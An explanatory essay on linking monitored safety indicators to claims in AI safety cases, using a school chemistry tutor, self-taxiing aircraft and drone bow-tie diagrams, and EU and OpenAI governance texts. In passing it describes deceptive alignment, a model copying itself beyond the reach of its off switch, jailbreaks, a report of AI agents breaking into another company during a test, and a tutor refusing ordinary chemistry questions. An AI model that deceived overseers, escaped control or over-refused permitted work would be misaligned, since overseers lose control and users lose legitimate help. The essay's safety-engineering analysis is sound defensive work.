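# Linking monitored indicators to the claims in an AI system's safety case

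## What a safety case claims and what a monitored indicator adds

A safety case is a written argument for why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, together with the evidence behind it. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military equipment have written safety cases for decades, usually to satisfy a regulator before the system goes into service. In the last few years, AI companies and government institutes have started to adapt the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A monitored indicator is a measurement taken while the system runs and tied in advance to one claim in the argument. If the reading turns bad, that claim is in doubt, and so is anything that depends on it.

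The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. Under that standard, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. Because the case is specific to an environment, one made for a model that answers questions behind a school login does not carry over to the same model with a web browser attached. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe to deploy", which allows for some risk, so somebody must decide how much is acceptable.

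### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a company wants to offer secondary schools a chemistry tutor built on a language model. One hazard is that a user gets instructions for making a toxic gas. The company therefore adds a filter, which is a smaller model that reads each request before it reaches the tutor and blocks the harmful ones.

The safety case for the tutor contains the claim that the filter stops at least 95% of harmful requests. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. "The filter is robust" would not qualify, because nobody could agree on what would make it false. The evidence is a test in which the company sent the filter 2,000 harmful requests and it stopped 1,940, or 97%. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the test to the claim. Here it is roughly that the test requests resemble the ones users will send, so the share stopped in use should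 be close to the share stopped in the test. Most of the doubt is about this step, though it is easy to leave unwritten because 97% is plainly more than 95%.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. For example, pupils may have discovered that the filter lets through requests written half in English and half in another language, which would count directly against the claim. Or the staff who wrote the 2,000 test requests may also have written the examples on which the company trained the filter. The figure of 1,940 would then be correct but a poor guide to how well the filter handles requests from strangers. A defeater has to be specific because a general objection, such as that testing is never complete, applies to every safety case and gives nobody anything to check.

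Two notations are in common use for setting all this out. Here is the same fragment in each.

```
Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)

Goal: The tutor is safe enough for use in secondary schools
  Context: text only, school accounts, no web access
  Strategy: argue over each route to harmful instructions
    Goal: The filter stops at least 95% of harmful requests
      Assumption: test requests resemble those that users send
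      Solution: the filter stopped 1,940 of 2,000 test requests

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE)

Claim: The tutor is safe enough for use in secondary schools
  Argument: each route to harmful instructions has a safeguard
    Claim: The filter stops at least 95% of harmful requests
      Argument: test requests resemble those that users send
        Evidence: the filter stopped 1,940 of 2,000 test requests
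```

GSN calls a claim a goal and an item of evidence a solution, and it has separate symbols for context and assumptions. CAE uses fewer symbols and has a separate node for the reasoning between evidence and claim. The choice of notation matters less than whether the weak step (that the tests resemble real use) is written down at all. The "routes to harmful instructions" come from a map of hazards and safeguards, often a bow-tie diagram.

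The effect of a false claim also depends on its height in the tree. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on self-driving cars by Volkswagen engineers and academics, points out that a false claim at the top means accidents and losses, and invalidates the whole case. Claims near the bottom fail more often but with less effect, because other safeguards and built-in margins keep a small fault from spreading upwards. If the filter stops only 93% of harmful requests, the tutor's own training to refuse them may still prevent harm. That gives the company some time to act if it learns of the shortfall.

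### From metric to indicator

Ratiu and colleagues list the ways a gap can open in a safety case: the evidence is weak, the breakdown of a claim into smaller claims leaves something out, or an assumption made during design stops being true in operation. A careful reviewer may catch weak evidence, and perhaps an omission, by reading the case before launch, but can't learn from it that pupils will write differently next spring. Monitoring is mainly for detecting such changes, though it can also reveal older mistakes.

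An indicator consists of a metric, a threshold, an exposure and a link to a claim. In the school example, reviewers could read randomly sampled requests each term until they have found 400 harmful ones, then count how many of those the filter let through. The metric is the share let through. The threshold is 5%, or 20 requests, which comes directly from the claim. The exposure is the amount of operation over which they count, in this case 400 harmful requests. It is needed to interpret the count, because 20 misses is 20% of 100 harmful requests but 0.2% of 10,000. A count of 21 breaches the threshold, although chance could explain a count that close to it.

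Most of what a company measures does not meet this definition. How fast the tutor replies and how many pupils return the next day are ordinary performance metrics (businesses call them key performance indicators), and no value of either would contradict a claim in the safety case. Even the filter's miss rate is only a metric until someone sets a threshold for it and links it to a claim. A miss rate of 4% may be acceptable if there is a strong second safeguard after the filter, and far too high if there is none.

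An alarm, unlike an indicator, responds to a single event so that a person or program can deal with it, for instance by suspending an account. One harmful request that gets past the filter may well justify an alarm, but it does not breach the indicator, because the claim allows for five in a hundred. Conversely, the share of harmful requests that the filter catches can fall from 97% to 92% over a term, breaching the indicator, without any single miss looking remarkable. Alarm and indicator coincide only when the claim allows no exceptions. If a safety case includes the claim that a model in training never reaches the open internet, the threshold is zero, so a single connection is an emergency and also breaches the indicator.

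The idea took its current form in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which uses the term "safety performance indicator", or SPI. In the standard's definition, which Ratiu and colleagues quote, an SPI is a metric "supported by evidence" whose comparison with a threshold serves to "condition" one of the safety case's claims. "Supported by evidence" means that the values come from observing the product in testing or in use. To "condition" a claim means to make its standing depend on whether the comparison is true or false. The definition does not mention exposure explicitly, but a threshold expressed as a rate requires it.

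UL 4600 also contains some rules about product changes that transfer well to AI. Makers must record which configuration of the product each reading came from, and must reconsider their SPIs when they assess the safety effect of a software update. A developer that retrains a language model every few weeks would need to store the model version with every count. Otherwise, good results from the old version could be used to support a claim about the new one.

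Indicators also differ in timing. A lagging indicator counts harm or near misses that have already occurred, such as collisions or, for the tutor, confirmed cases in which a pupil obtained usable instructions. A leading indicator is meant to give warning before harm occurs. Ratiu and colleagues give the example of fail-safes that activate unexpectedly. Nobody has been hurt, but the system is relying on its last defences more than its designers planned. The filter's miss rate is also a leading indicator, as long as other safeguards still catch what gets past the filter. UL 4600 does not accept a set made up of lagging indicators alone, because they change only after harm or a near miss has occurred. Lagging counts are still useful for checking whether the leading indicators predict anything. The standard highly recommends comparing the leading metrics' predictions with later lagging results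 and recalibrating the leading metrics.

### Why a breach counts for more than its absence

A breached indicator counts against its claim. Ratiu and colleagues define the logical relation so that the claim is false whenever the SPI is false. In their account, the claim can also be false while the SPI is true, because the SPI does not catch every way the claim can fail, so an unbreached indicator does not prove the claim.

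Suppose the school filter actually lets through 8% of harmful requests, so the claim that it blocks 95% is false. If reviewers look at only 20 harmful requests and treat two or more misses as a breach, they will see no breach about 52% of the time. If they look at 400 and treat 21 or more misses as a breach, they will see no breach only about 1–2% of the time. How strongly the absence of a breach supports the claim therefore depends on how probable a breach would have been if the claim were false.

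A larger sample fixes only part of the problem. If the reviewers cannot read Turkish and skip requests written in it, reviewing more English requests will not reveal that the filter fails in Turkish. A full safety case is also large, and Ratiu and colleagues accept that safety engineers can attach indicators to only some of its claims. They list as a possible defeater of the whole method that, in an open and changing world, there may be no set of indicators sufficient to detect when a safety case has stopped being valid. They do not claim to refute this, but propose watching for signs of it, such as losses that occur while every lower-level indicator is within its threshold.

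Their inference from a false SPI to a false claim is a little too strict. It nearly holds for a count of collisions, but less so for a metric that depends on a sample and on the judgement of reviewers, who may mark an innocent question as harmful. A breach of such a metric is a strong reason to doubt the claim and to investigate. The investigation may find that the measurement was at fault, but it would be a mistake to start from that assumption, since it is always the more convenient one.

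A similar caution applies to testing models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Such a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't show that the model lacks one, because a better attempt might have found it.

### From aviation to autonomous vehicles

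Well before anyone applied the method to AI, airlines, airports and air traffic services were counting events such as runway incursions and comparing the rates with targets. They also call these measures safety performance indicators, but use them to manage safety across an organisation, and the indicators need not be linked to a claim in a written argument. If the rate of runway incursions rises, managers know to investigate the runways, but the rate alone does not show them which part of the reasoning has failed.

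In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ibrahim Habli and Ganesh Pai proposed to make that connection under the name of dynamic safety cases, with an example from aviation. In their scheme the safety argument does not stay as it was on the day of approval. Operators go on revising it, and their confidence in it, from operating data throughout the life of the system. (Habli is also one of the three authors of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so the line from aviation to frontier AI is fairly direct.)

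UL 4600, first published in 2020 mainly for autonomous vehicles, requires indicators to be linked to claims. Ratiu and colleagues explain that car makers needed this link because their software is highly complex, updates arrive in short cycles, and the roads change in ways that no designer foresaw. These reasons apply at least as well to language models. Car makers can also collect data from a connected fleet and send out a correction before anyone has a crash. An AI company can do much the same if it runs its model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights, because it can then neither observe most of the use nor withdraw the copies.

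### Where safety cases for frontier AI stand in late 2026

Feakins and colleagues call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent", which seems fair. AISI began working on safety cases because developers approach safety in different ways, and a safety case lets each developer argue from its own technology and setting. In an early account of this work, AISI named two developers that had included the idea in their plans for highly capable models. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policies for a future level of capability, and Google DeepMind had listed a safety case, checked by people who try to break the safeguards, among its deployment measures.

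In May 2025 AISI presented a worked example, written with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. It described such a case as an ongoing process, because the assumptions need rechecking when someone discovers a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards) or when a non-AI step on the route to harm becomes easier. Car makers adopted indicators for the same reason.

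OpenAI made a more demanding statement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, about two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

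The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, both inside the company and to the public. Under one practice it reports, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. This is close to an indicator because it has a metric and a threshold, but it would also need an exposure and a claim, presumably that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. Another practice, an alert that reaches a person on call and pauses the run, is an alarm rather than an indicator.

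In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the guidelines would put the field "miles ahead" of its present state if OpenAI carried them out in full, but he was not sure that even this would be enough. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had already introduced, and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Since seven weeks is a short time to reach a "north star", it is more likely that OpenAI now writes documents of this kind but still regards the full standard as some way off.

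OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

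The closest parallel in regulation is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. It requires a developer that signs it to write a Model Report before placing a model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, are acceptable. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which in safety-case terms are defeaters.

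Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The first example of such grounds is that one of the listed conditions has come about. Other examples include serious incidents, near misses and material changes in how people use the model. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release, partly to find out whether an update is due. The developer must give the EU's AI Office access to a confirmed update within five business days.

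The Code is voluntary. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. A company may show in some other way that it complies with the underlying law, the AI Act. The Commission has had power to enforce the Act against such developers since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI states in its governance framework that it documents both the justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

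Neither Measure 7.2 nor OpenAI's sentence requires a number. A developer could list "jailbreaks become widespread" as a condition without specifying how many successful jailbreaks, among how many requests, would count as widespread. Two people in the same company could then look at the same month of data and disagree about whether the condition had been met. Adding a metric, a threshold and an exposure turns the condition into an indicator, and people then have to work through most of that disagreement before the data arrive.

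## Mapping hazards and safeguards, and deriving the argument from the map

Each indicator needs a claim, and a team that writes its claims from memory will probably write about whatever it has already tested. The school tutor's safety case claimed that each route to harmful instructions has a safeguard, which is worth arguing only if somebody has first listed the routes. A common way to list them is a bow-tie diagram, which runs from causes through preventive measures to a top event, then through recovery measures to consequences. The team can then derive most of the claims from the diagram almost mechanically.

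### Drawing the diagram

NASA engineers drew several bow-tie diagrams for a fleet of small drones that would fly out of their pilots' sight. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, describes the resulting safety case, which the US Federal Aviation Administration accepted as the basis for approving the flights.

The work starts with the operating context. In the drone case, this is the ordinary activity of flying drones beyond their pilots' sight inside a defined block of airspace. The activity is hazardous because other aircraft may enter that airspace, but it is also the purpose of the flight, so the only way to remove the hazard is to cancel the operation. What the team later writes about causes and safeguards holds only for this context.

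The next element of the map is the top event, the moment when control over the hazard is lost. The drone team chose the loss of safe separation between a drone and a manned aircraft. Nobody is hurt at that point, and the two aircraft may still miss each other.

The causes go on the left of the top event and the consequences on the right. Here one cause is a manned aircraft entering the airspace, and one consequence is a mid-air collision. Causes often come from an earlier study. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) takes them from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers examine how each signal or flow in a system could deviate from its design. For example, the deviation "no level signal received by the controller" becomes the cause "sensor failure or lost communication" in a bow tie about losing control of a dam's spillway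 gates.

Last, the team places safeguards on each path. A preventive measure sits between a cause and the top event, and a recovery measure sits between the top event and a consequence. A safeguard can appear on both sides if it does something different on each. For example, the drone pilots' safety actions appear on both sides because they involve different procedures before and after the loss of separation. More detailed diagrams also show the conditions that would make a safeguard fail and how the operator addresses them.

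Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, apply the same steps to a model that copies itself during or just after training. The causes include the model having access to extra hardware or persuading someone to provide it. Preventive measures include cutting the machines off from outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. The consequences include copies that the off switch cannot shut down and doubt about whether anyone has found them all. Recovery measures include automated detection of copies and a response plan.

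The placement of every safeguard depends on the wording of the top event, which people tend to rush. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example whose top event is an AI providing information on how to make dangerous bioweapons. It places the censoring of model outputs on the right, among the recovery measures. That is correct if the event is the model composing the text. If the event is a user receiving the text, a filter that blocks it acts before the event and belongs on the left. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) has a similar problem. Its top event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent, yet it puts human oversight on the right, where it would have to work after humans had lost control. For each recovery measure, it helps to ask whether it could still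 work after the top event has happened.

Both of these AI examples also list red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a preventive measure. Red teaming before launch can lead developers to repair a safeguard and can provide evidence of how well the safeguard works, but it does not itself block harmful requests once the system is in operation.

A real system needs many diagrams, because each hazard can have several top events. In the drone case, a manned aircraft entering the airspace is a cause in one bow tie and the top event in another, and ground radar protects against different causes in different diagrams. Denney, Pai and Whiteside found that diagrams drawn separately were hard to keep consistent, so they moved to a single list of events and safeguards, with each bow tie showing part of it. The list also helps with monitoring, because a shared safeguard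 then has one record of its performance, even if the claims that depend on it allow different failure rates.

### The taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through a bow tie for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. The aim is to keep the aircraft within a permitted distance of the centreline and, above all, on the runway.

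```
OPERATING CONTEXT
  taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk,
  in low visibility, with no crosswind

CAUSES
  E1  controller fault steers the aircraft off the centreline
  E2  centreline markings are hidden or not visible
          |
PREVENTIVE MEASURES
  B1  runtime monitoring       B2  controller failover
  B3  redundancy               B4  perception failover
          |
TOP EVENT
  E3  aircraft leaves the allowed band around the centreline
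          |
RECOVERY MEASURE
  B5  emergency braking
          |
CONSEQUENCE
  E4  aircraft leaves the runway sideways
```

The drawing groups the four preventive measures, but in a full bow tie each sits on the path of the cause it acts against. Perception failover, for example, acts against hidden markings by disengaging the neural network after the aircraft has been out of position for a specified distance or time. Each safeguard is also a system of smaller controls and can have its own bow tie one level down.

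Hidden markings are likely to cause trouble for a network that learned from examples. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), an earlier presentation of the same system, describes a camera on the wing and a network trained on clear and overcast weather. The anomalies it covers include shadows, an obscured centreline and a runway intersection where the line is missing.

The context is deliberately much narrower than "taxiing", because braking takes longer on a wet surface and markings are harder to see at dusk. A figure for how well either safeguard works in dry daylight would be of little use here. Denney and Pai therefore treat this diagram as a fragment of a larger model, with other diagrams for other conditions, causes and consequences.

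### Working backwards to the claims

The argument starts at the right-hand end of the diagram and moves left. A consequence is acceptably rare if the events that lead to it are rare enough and the safeguards between them are in place and effective. The same reasoning applies to each of those events, back to the original causes. The diagram shows nothing before these causes, so for each one the argument relies on a stated probability and the evidence for it.

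Applied to the taxiing aircraft, this gives nine claims, all of them limited to the operating context above.

```
C1  The aircraft leaves the runway sideways no more often than
    the safety target allows.

    C2  It leaves the allowed band no more often than stated.

C3  Controller faults steer it off the centreline no more
            often than stated.
        C4  Markings are hidden or not visible no more often
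            than stated.
        C5  Runtime monitoring is in place and effective.
        C6  Controller failover is in place and effective.
        C7  Redundancy is in place and effective.
        C8  Perception failover is in place and effective.

    C9  Emergency braking is in place and effective.
```

A safeguard is "effective" here if it reaches a stated integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed in this context. Being "in place" is a separate condition. A failover mechanism that passed every test does no good on an aircraft whose crew has switched it off. Similarly, an AI company's engineers might forget to connect a filter to a new version of the product.

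The argument runs from right to left, but the calculation behind it runs from left to right. With a single recovery measure, the probability of the consequence is the probability of the top event multiplied by the probability that the recovery measure fails:

Pr(E4) = Pr(E3) × (1 − integrity of B5)

Two paths lead to the top event, and its probability combines them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller fault gets past its safeguards in 1% of taxi operations and hidden markings get past theirs in 2%. Adding the two percentages would count operations with both failures twice. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.02% of operations, so the top event occurs in 1 + 2 − 0.02 = 2.98% of them. If braking then works 99 times in 100, sideways departures occur in about 0.03% of operations. Denney, Pai and Whiteside use this method, called inclusion-exclusion, to calculate the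 drones' risk.

Designers can use the same relation in reverse to set the limits in the lower claims. Denney and Pai's illustrative target is one sideways departure per million taxi operations. If braking fails once in a hundred times, the aircraft may leave the allowed band at most once in 10,000 operations, and the team can divide that allowance between the two causes. This calculation supplies the number for "no more often than stated." Nobody should therefore relax a lower claim without checking the effect on C1.

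Feakins and colleagues arrange part of their frontier AI argument similarly. In their example, the top goal rests on a set of hazardous events, one of which is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. Beneath each event, however, they group the argument by controls in development, in deployment and after deployment. This makes it easy to see which controls should exist at each stage, but it does not by itself show which cause each control is meant to stop from leading to the event. If a deployed safeguard gave a bad reading, people would still have to work out which path to the event had opened. A developer could show both the stages and the paths by drawing the bow tie first and labelling each safeguard with its stage.

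### Attaching indicators to events and safeguards

Of the nine claims, C1 to C4 are about how often an event happens, and C5 to C9 are about how well a safeguard works. Denney and Pai attach indicators to both kinds of claim and convert each stated probability into a threshold on a count. For perception failover, the indicator has the form "at most *y* failed disengagements in *n* taxi operations", where *y* and *n* depend on the integrity the team has stated.

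The table gives one possible indicator for five of the claims. Each would also need a threshold.

| Claim | What to count | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| C1: leaving the runway is rare enough | Sideways departures from the runway | Taxi operations in this context |
| C2: leaving the band is rare enough | Departures from the allowed band | Taxi operations in this context |
| C4: hidden markings are rare enough | Operations in which the markings were hidden or not visible | Taxi operations in this context |
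| C8: perception failover is effective | Failures to disengage the network | Occasions that called for disengagement |
| C9: emergency braking is effective | Departures from the band that braking did not stop on the runway | Departures from the allowed band |

A safeguard's integrity concerns the occasions when something calls on it, so the natural measure of its exposure is the number of those occasions. Denney and Pai instead count taxi operations in the stated context, and subtract the failures from that total to get the number of successful disengagements. This is right only if every operation calls for a disengagement. If the markings are visible on most trips, the subtraction counts trips where perception failover had nothing to do as successes, and so overestimates its integrity.

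Denney, Pai and Whiteside distinguish a safeguard's integrity from its reliability, which covers all of its failures, including those with no bearing on safety. For example, a failover that disengages a healthy network may stop the aircraft needlessly. The 2023 presentation lists not stopping too often as a performance goal, but needless stops do not count against C8. Adding them to dangerous failures would produce a figure that is unusable in the calculation for C1.

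Separate indicators for events and safeguards make a bad result easier to trace. Suppose the aircraft leaves the allowed band more often than stated. If runway markings are hidden more often and perception failover works as well as before, the runway is the first place to look, because its paint may have worn off. If the markings are as visible as before but disengagements fail more often, something has changed in the aircraft or in how people operate it. A count of sideways departures alone could not distinguish these causes, and at one departure per million operations it would rarely change.

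Counts of the top event are particularly useful because they accumulate much faster than counts of the consequence, and each one records a loss of control from which the system recovered. An operator who looks only at C1 could have a perfect record because the brakes prevent an accident every week.

### The consistency test

In a safety case with dozens of diagrams and hundreds of claims, the argument and the indicators can easily stop matching. Engineers add a metric to a dashboard without updating the argument, or revise a claim after an incident without updating the indicators. Denney and Pai propose checking that every quantity in the argument has an indicator and that every indicator has a reason in the argument.

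They outline the test with two procedures. The first extracts the indicators from an argument. The second takes a set of indicators and builds the bare argument that would justify them, in the form of the nine claims above. If a team starts with its indicators, builds the bare argument and extracts the indicators again, it should get back exactly the set it started with. If it starts with its real argument, extracts the indicators and rebuilds the argument, the result may leave out some of the original, which the test allows, because the real argument can contain reasoning with no number in it, such as why the test runways resemble the ones in service.

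A team with a safety case can do this by comparing the list of quantities in its argument with the list of indicators it monitors. Suppose C4 includes the statement that the markings are hidden in at most 5% of taxi operations, based on a survey before launch, and nobody records visibility afterwards. The argument then contains a quantity without an indicator. Rubber from aircraft tyres could cover the paint over the following year and make C4 false while every dashboard reading stayed within its threshold.

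The opposite fault, an indicator with no claim, is easier to overlook because it looks like diligence. For example, the school tutor's dashboard might turn red whenever the tutor refuses more than 3% of requests, even though no claim in the safety case is about refusals. When it turned red, staff could not tell what was in doubt. Pupils might be sending more harmful requests, or the tutor might have become too cautious about ordinary chemistry. The company could remove the threshold and keep the refusal rate as a performance metric. Or the indicator may be the first sign that the argument needs a claim about how often harmful requests arrive, which is the frequency of a cause. The company could then add that claim and measure the frequency directly.

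The test has a narrow scope. Denney and Pai leave out changes to the map, such as replacing one safeguard with another, and describe the formal version only in outline. A statement with no number in it can pass the test without an indicator, even when a great deal depends on it. A cause missing from the map will also be missing from both lists, so comparing them will not reveal the omission.

The pair had built a first version of this into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety cases. It imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators, and shows each one next to the claim, event or safeguard it belongs to, in green if the condition on its threshold holds and in red if it doesn't. A spreadsheet with the same columns would be enough for a small system if somebody keeps it up to date.

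### What bow ties are good for, and where they fail

Koessler and Schuett recommend bow tie diagrams to AI companies mainly because the diagrams direct attention to safeguards. Most other techniques in their review focus on what might go wrong or how likely it is, which gives a less complete picture of the remaining risk. A bow tie is also quick to draw, and a manager or an auditor can follow it without training and easily spot any path that has no safeguards.

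Their main objection is that the diagram assumes a linear chain from cause to consequence. It leaves out interactions between causes, between consequences and between safeguards, so they consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, where each company's decision changes what the others do. The taxiing example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Standing water could hide the markings and also weaken the brakes, making a cause more frequent and a recovery measure less effective at once, but the diagram puts these at opposite ends with no line between them. Specifying the operating context partly helps, because a team that writes "wet runway" into it has to estimate both the cause's frequency and the brakes' effectiveness on a wet runway. It does not help with conditions that nobody thought to write down. Denney and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty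 in 2023, when they listed dependencies between safeguards as a future addition to their model.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the usual alternative for such cases. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive, then looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, badly timed or wrong for the situation, even if no component has broken. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a researcher who, after many conversations with a model, secretly becomes convinced that it is conscious and gives it internet access to free it. A bow tie could include that path only if somebody had already thought of it, whereas STPA includes questions meant to help analysts find such paths. Gipiškis and colleagues likewise write that STPA accounts for interactions between components and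 bow-tie analysis does not.

STPA takes much more effort, however, and has no standard procedure. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that it may find different causes rather than more. They advise starting with bow ties and using STPA to expand on the complex issues, which seems sensible for indicators too. The bow tie gives a team claims it can start measuring soon, and STPA can later show where two of those claims depend on the same thing.

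Two of their other reservations apply to any map. A bow tie often makes existing knowledge explicit without adding to it. A diagram that shows every route to harm, with the safeguards on each, would also help an attacker, so a company may have to keep some of its maps confidential.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM and asked each to draw a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had already tried to reduce. The interviews lasted about an hour and included other exercises, so a rough diagram of a single risk evidently does not take long. Fourteen developers described checks on whether an agent had completed its action correctly, 11 filtered the data going in or out, and seven made the agent wait for a person's approval.

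The developers knew much less about how well these safeguards worked. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the control was itself a language model, which one called "another point of failure". Ten had trouble assessing the risks, for example because they had no reliable record of the correct answers. Another developer had put a disclaimer on the product and described it as a "crappy solution". A bow-tie diagram represents that disclaimer and an access control in the same way, as a box.

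The study is limited evidence about bow ties. The developers all worked for one company and reported on their own work, and the interviewers asked about safeguards that the teams had already applied, so the exercise was more likely to record existing knowledge than to expose gaps. Lee and colleagues used the diagram to structure a conversation and did not test whether it made any product safer. Still, the answers suggest that an AI company deriving claims from its map can usually confirm that a safeguard is in place, but would have to guess the integrity of many safeguards.

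## Building the case when hazards cannot be fully listed

The claims about the taxiing aircraft all come from its map, so a cause missing from the map has no claim, safeguard or indicator. The map can be fairly complete for an aircraft on a runway, because the aircraft does one thing in one kind of place and engineers have decades of accident reports to read. A safety case for a general-purpose AI model has to cover many tasks in many settings, without decades of accident reports to draw on.

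### Why the list stays incomplete

Safety standards usually begin with a product's intended use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers of frontier AI must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that the methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

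Hazards are hard to list fully partly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools attached to it and the other systems it interacts with. A new capability can therefore appear months after release without any change to the model. If a school connects the chemistry tutor to its system for ordering laboratory supplies, a pupil may be able to get the chemicals as well as the instructions. The school has probably never read the safety case, which specified text only.

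Users also adapt to safeguards, unlike physical hazards such as a wet runway. Pupils who find one kind of request blocked will try another, so a repair can lead to a hazard that did not exist when the team drew up its list. The team also has little accident history to learn from. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that catastrophic loss of control over an AI system has no precedents.

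### The missing premise

Many safety cases argue that the system is safe enough because the developer has controlled every hazard it identified. In the example by Feakins and colleagues, the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact rests on controlling two hazardous events: deceptive alignment and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They chose these two as illustrations and say it is unclear which hazardous events belong on such a list. Proving that both are under control would support the goal only if nothing else were likely to cause a catastrophe.

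Suppose the school tutor may cause at most one serious harm per million sessions, and the listed hazards together account for 0.4. The company meets this target only if the unlisted hazards account for no more than 0.6, and the list contains no figure for them. If they account for 3, the company could halve the risk from every listed hazard and the total would still be 3.2, more than three times the target.

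*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) reviews the literature on older industries where the count of minor incidents and injuries has stopped improving. Some of these industries then suffer large fatal accidents that seem unconnected to the risks they thought they faced or to how they measured safety.

### Ways to build the list

The quickest method is to go through a risk taxonomy, a ready-made catalogue of harms, and ask whether each could arise in the system's setting. Ziosi and colleagues note a growing number of taxonomies, including some for single contexts such as chatbots, mental health or deepfakes. A taxonomy can help a team find harms outside its own field. For example, the chemists who built the tutor might not think of a pupil telling it about self-harm. But an entry such as "misuse" doesn't explain how the harm would come about, and a taxonomy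 includes only harms that somebody has already thought of.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes risk modeling as two linked tasks, laying out each causal step from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how severe the outcome is. For the tutor, the steps might be that a pupil wants to make a toxic gas, gets a request past the filter, receives usable instructions, finds the materials and releases the gas near other people. Only two of these five steps, getting past the filter and receiving the instructions, involve the AI. This fits the paper's view that a capability score is an input to the risk estimate, not a measure of risk. The paper also finds that published scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually do not cover the whole causal chain.

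The method works best where people already know the steps that lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues point out that for cyber misuse, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, provides a standard breakdown of those steps, and decades of threat intelligence provide a basis for estimating their probabilities. They found no such breakdown for loss of control, and they consider tests of what a model tends to do of its own accord too immature to supply the probabilities. In either domain, the method misses any path to harm that nobody thinks of.

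STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions and missing feedback, does not need a suspected path to start from. Once the analysts have named the losses to avoid and drawn the controllers, they ask of each control action whether harm could follow if the controller:

- does not take it;
- takes it;
- takes it too early, too late or out of order;
- stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

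Only then do they look for reasons why this might happen. One control action for the tutor is suspending a pupil's account. Even if the filter, the alert and the suspension button all worked, staff might do this too late because the alert arrived during half-term and sat in an inbox for nine days.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of an AI control safety case, which argues that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations. STPA does not give probabilities. Analysts will also not examine a controller they left out of their diagram, and two competent analysts may well draw different diagrams.

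### A case from inside AI companies

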